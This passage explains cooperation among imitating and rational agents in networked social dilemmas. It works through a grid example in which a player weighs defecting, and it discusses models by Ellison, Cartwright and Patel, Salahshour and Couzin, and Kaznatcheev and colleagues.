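When Gil defects, his neighbours see him earn 24, while the best-paid cooperators they can see earn 20. All four copy him, and he earns nothing in the next round. Each of the four now earns 18 from their three other neighbours, and no cooperator beside them earns more than 14, so they never switch back. The cooperators further out can see others earning 20, so they don't copy anyone who earns 18, and defection spreads no further than these five players.

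Gil can't repair the damage by cooperating again. That would lower his payoff by 4 and raise his neighbours' payoffs to 24, so the players beyond them would start defecting too.

Cooperating is therefore at least as good for Gil as defecting if 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 24, or δ ≥ 1/6. This threshold equals c/b, as it does under grim trigger, because his neighbours' copying punishes him just as grim trigger would. A myopic best responder in his place would defect, since 24 is more than 20. But over two rounds, cooperating earns him 40 and defecting earns 24, so he needs very little foresight to cooperate. The agents in Dercole and colleagues' model, who look a few rounds ahead, also cooperate because they expect to lose partners if they defect.

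Duersch and colleagues give a similar example with two players. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver earns 4. Against an imitator who starts by swerving, always going straight earns 4 once and then 0 in every later round, so a patient player who wants to maximize her own payoff does best to swerve every time.

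Other researchers have found the same incentive in quite different models. In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) added one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own past games. Behaviour in this population spreads by contagion, so the rational player sometimes gains by acting against its short-term interest.

In *Imitation and the Incentive to Contribute Early in a Sequential Public Good Game*, Cartwright and Patel (2010) studied people who decide one after another whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. A self-interested person who expects enough imitation will contribute if they are early enough in the sequence. Cartwright and Patel conclude that the share of imitators in experiments is high enough to create this incentive, although the incentive weakens as the group grows.

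Gil's example favours cooperation because everyone starts out cooperating and his neighbours are certain to copy him if he defects. If his neighbours were all defecting instead, he would lose 4 in every round he cooperated and nobody would copy him, so he would defect.

Random copying also weakens Gil's incentive. Suppose that each round every player copies a randomly chosen neighbour, whatever that neighbour earned. Imitators behave roughly this way under death-birth updating with weak selection, except that they revise one at a time. If Gil cooperates, each neighbour becomes 25 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which adds one cooperating neighbour on average. Cooperating therefore lowers his payoff by 4 now and raises it by 6 a round later.

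If Gil counts only the next round, cooperating is worthwhile when 6δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 2/3, so he must be much more patient than before, when he needed only δ ≥ 1/6. With k neighbours, the condition is δb ≥ kc. For a very patient player this is nearly the rule b/c > k, although Gil is calculating instead of copying. Effects in later rounds make cooperation somewhat more attractive than this condition implies.

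### When everyone is rational and knows it

Gil cooperates because he expects his neighbours to copy him, so his reasoning fails if they are rational as well. If everyone knows the game will last exactly 100 rounds, Gil cooperates with imitators 99 times and defects only in the last round, when nobody can react. But if the players all know that everyone is rational, they expect defection in the last round whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they all defect 100 times.

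*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) describes a model in which rational people contribute in turn, seeing some earlier contributions but not knowing their own place in the sequence. They can all contribute fully, because each might still influence people who come later. If everyone knows their position, the last people have a reason to free-ride, so the people before them lose their reason to contribute.

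Rational players can cooperate if nobody knows when the game will end. They could even do so by agreeing to imitate. Gil's calculation shows that if everyone else on the grid starts by cooperating and copies the best earner, no single player with δ ≥ 1/6 gains by doing anything else, so universal imitation is a Nash equilibrium.

Rational players wouldn't always want to keep copying after someone had defected. Suppose Gil defects by mistake and his four neighbours copy him. Dan is diagonally next to Gil, so two of those defectors are his neighbours, and he earns 8 per round as long as everyone keeps copying.

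If Dan defects for one round, he earns 12 and cuts the payoffs of the two defectors beside him from 18 to 12. Both can see a cooperator earning 14, so they start cooperating again. Dan can then return to cooperating and earn 20 in every later round. A rational Dan would therefore break the rule, and players who know that others are rational can't rely on everyone to copy.

Rational neighbours may also be too patient to punish (see the section on repeated play). With these payoffs, neighbours who follow grim trigger on a network without loops gain by punishing Gil only if δ is below 2/9. Imitators punish Gil however much they care about the future, so a patient player can expect them to retaliate even when it couldn't expect rational neighbours using this strategy to do so.

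Milder punishments like Ellison's can restore cooperation among patient rational players, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too.

### Rational agents with evolved preferences

The arguments so far assume that rational agents care only about their own payoffs. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, drop this assumption. Their agents are rational but may also value what the other player earns. An agent with weight a, between 0 and 1, acts as if its payoff were

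(1 − a) × its own payoff + a × the other player's payoff

Each pair of agents plays a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their own valuations of the outcomes. The weight a then evolves, because an agent's number of offspring depends on its actual payoff and its offspring usually inherit its weight.

As before, R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a defector earns T and a cooperator S when they meet. An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if R is greater than (1 − a)T + aS, which means that

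a > (T − R)/(T − S)

It prefers to defect against a defector if P is greater than (1 − a)S + aT, which means that

a < (P − S)/(T − S)

Salahshour and Couzin use T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 and vary R. If R = 4.5, the two thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2:

| Weight on the other's payoff | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Defects | Defects |
| Between 0.1 and 0.2 | Cooperates | Defects |
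| Above 0.2 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Agents in the middle row are conditional cooperators. They exist only if the second threshold is higher than the first, which here requires R to be above 4. If R = 3, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, and agents with weights between them cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

The simulations started with 10,000 selfish agents, and one offspring in a thousand received a random weight. Cooperation evolved when R was above 4, even in a well-mixed population, although unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and defectors kept displacing one another. Two conditional cooperators can reach either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and in the model they randomise. With a weight of 0.15 each, each cooperates half the time and they earn about 2.6 on average, while two unconditional cooperators earn 4.5. Unconditional cooperators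 therefore spread, which lets defectors exploit them and multiply. Conditional cooperators then do best, because they refuse to cooperate with defectors.

This mechanism doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma with a benefit b and a cost c, because both thresholds equal c/(b + c) and no agent cooperates conditionally. Agents above the threshold always cooperate, and those below it always defect. On a network, inheriting a weight would then be the same as inheriting an action, as in an ordinary imitation model, and cooperation would again depend on clusters.

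Salahshour and Couzin compared their rational agents with imitators on a grid where each agent had four neighbours. The imitators cooperated when their chance of copying an agent grew exponentially with that agent's payoff, but not when it was proportional to the payoff. The rational agents cooperated over a wider range of payoffs, and they cooperated only slightly more on the grid than in a well-mixed population.

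The comparison is uneven because the rational agents can see how much each opponent cares about others and can treat each one differently, while the imitators lack this information. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge this and say they wanted to compare their model with the standard version of network reciprocity.

Salahshour and Couzin's strongest assumption is that everyone can see the weight each agent gives to others. Caring about others helps an agent only because opponents see it and respond by cooperating. If weights were hidden, a selfish agent who passed for a generous one could receive cooperation without cooperating. They think the assumption is reasonable for small groups or where people have reputations, and leave the effects of uncertainty to later work.

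*Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) models agents without visible types. The agents' beliefs about the payoffs evolve and may be false. Each agent estimates from its own experience how often its neighbours cooperate, then does whatever seems best given the payoffs it believes in. The agents are placed on random networks of 500, with three neighbours each, and reproduce by death-birth updating based on the real payoffs.

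When the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was about 4.3, most agents came to hold beliefs about the payoffs that made cooperation the only rational choice, and none saw the game as a prisoner's dilemma. When b/c was about 2.1, most recognised the prisoner's dilemma and defected. For this kind of network, the theory of imitation predicts that the change occurs at b/c = 3, the number of neighbours.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues also let some agents treat what they would have done in a neighbour's place as evidence about that neighbour. When both this habit and the beliefs about payoffs could evolve, the change came at a ratio close to 3. When only the beliefs could evolve, cooperation survived at somewhat lower ratios.

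In Salahshour and Couzin's model, the network hardly matters because agents recognise one another's preferences. The agents in Kaznatcheev and colleagues' model can't do this, and they would not cooperate at all without a network. Of these models, Kaznatcheev and colleagues' comes closest to extending the rule b/c > k to agents who reason, but its agents reason from false beliefs.

Whether such agents count as rational depends on the definition. Colman defines rational choice as acting on one's preferences, given one's knowledge and beliefs at the time, which would include both kinds of agent. He also quotes David Hume, who thought a desire was unreasonable only if it rested on a false supposition or led someone to choose the wrong means. Hume's standard would fault an agent for misjudging its own payoff but not for caring about a neighbour's. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that a cooperating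 agent who suddenly saw the true payoffs could earn more, at least in the short term, by exploiting its neighbours.
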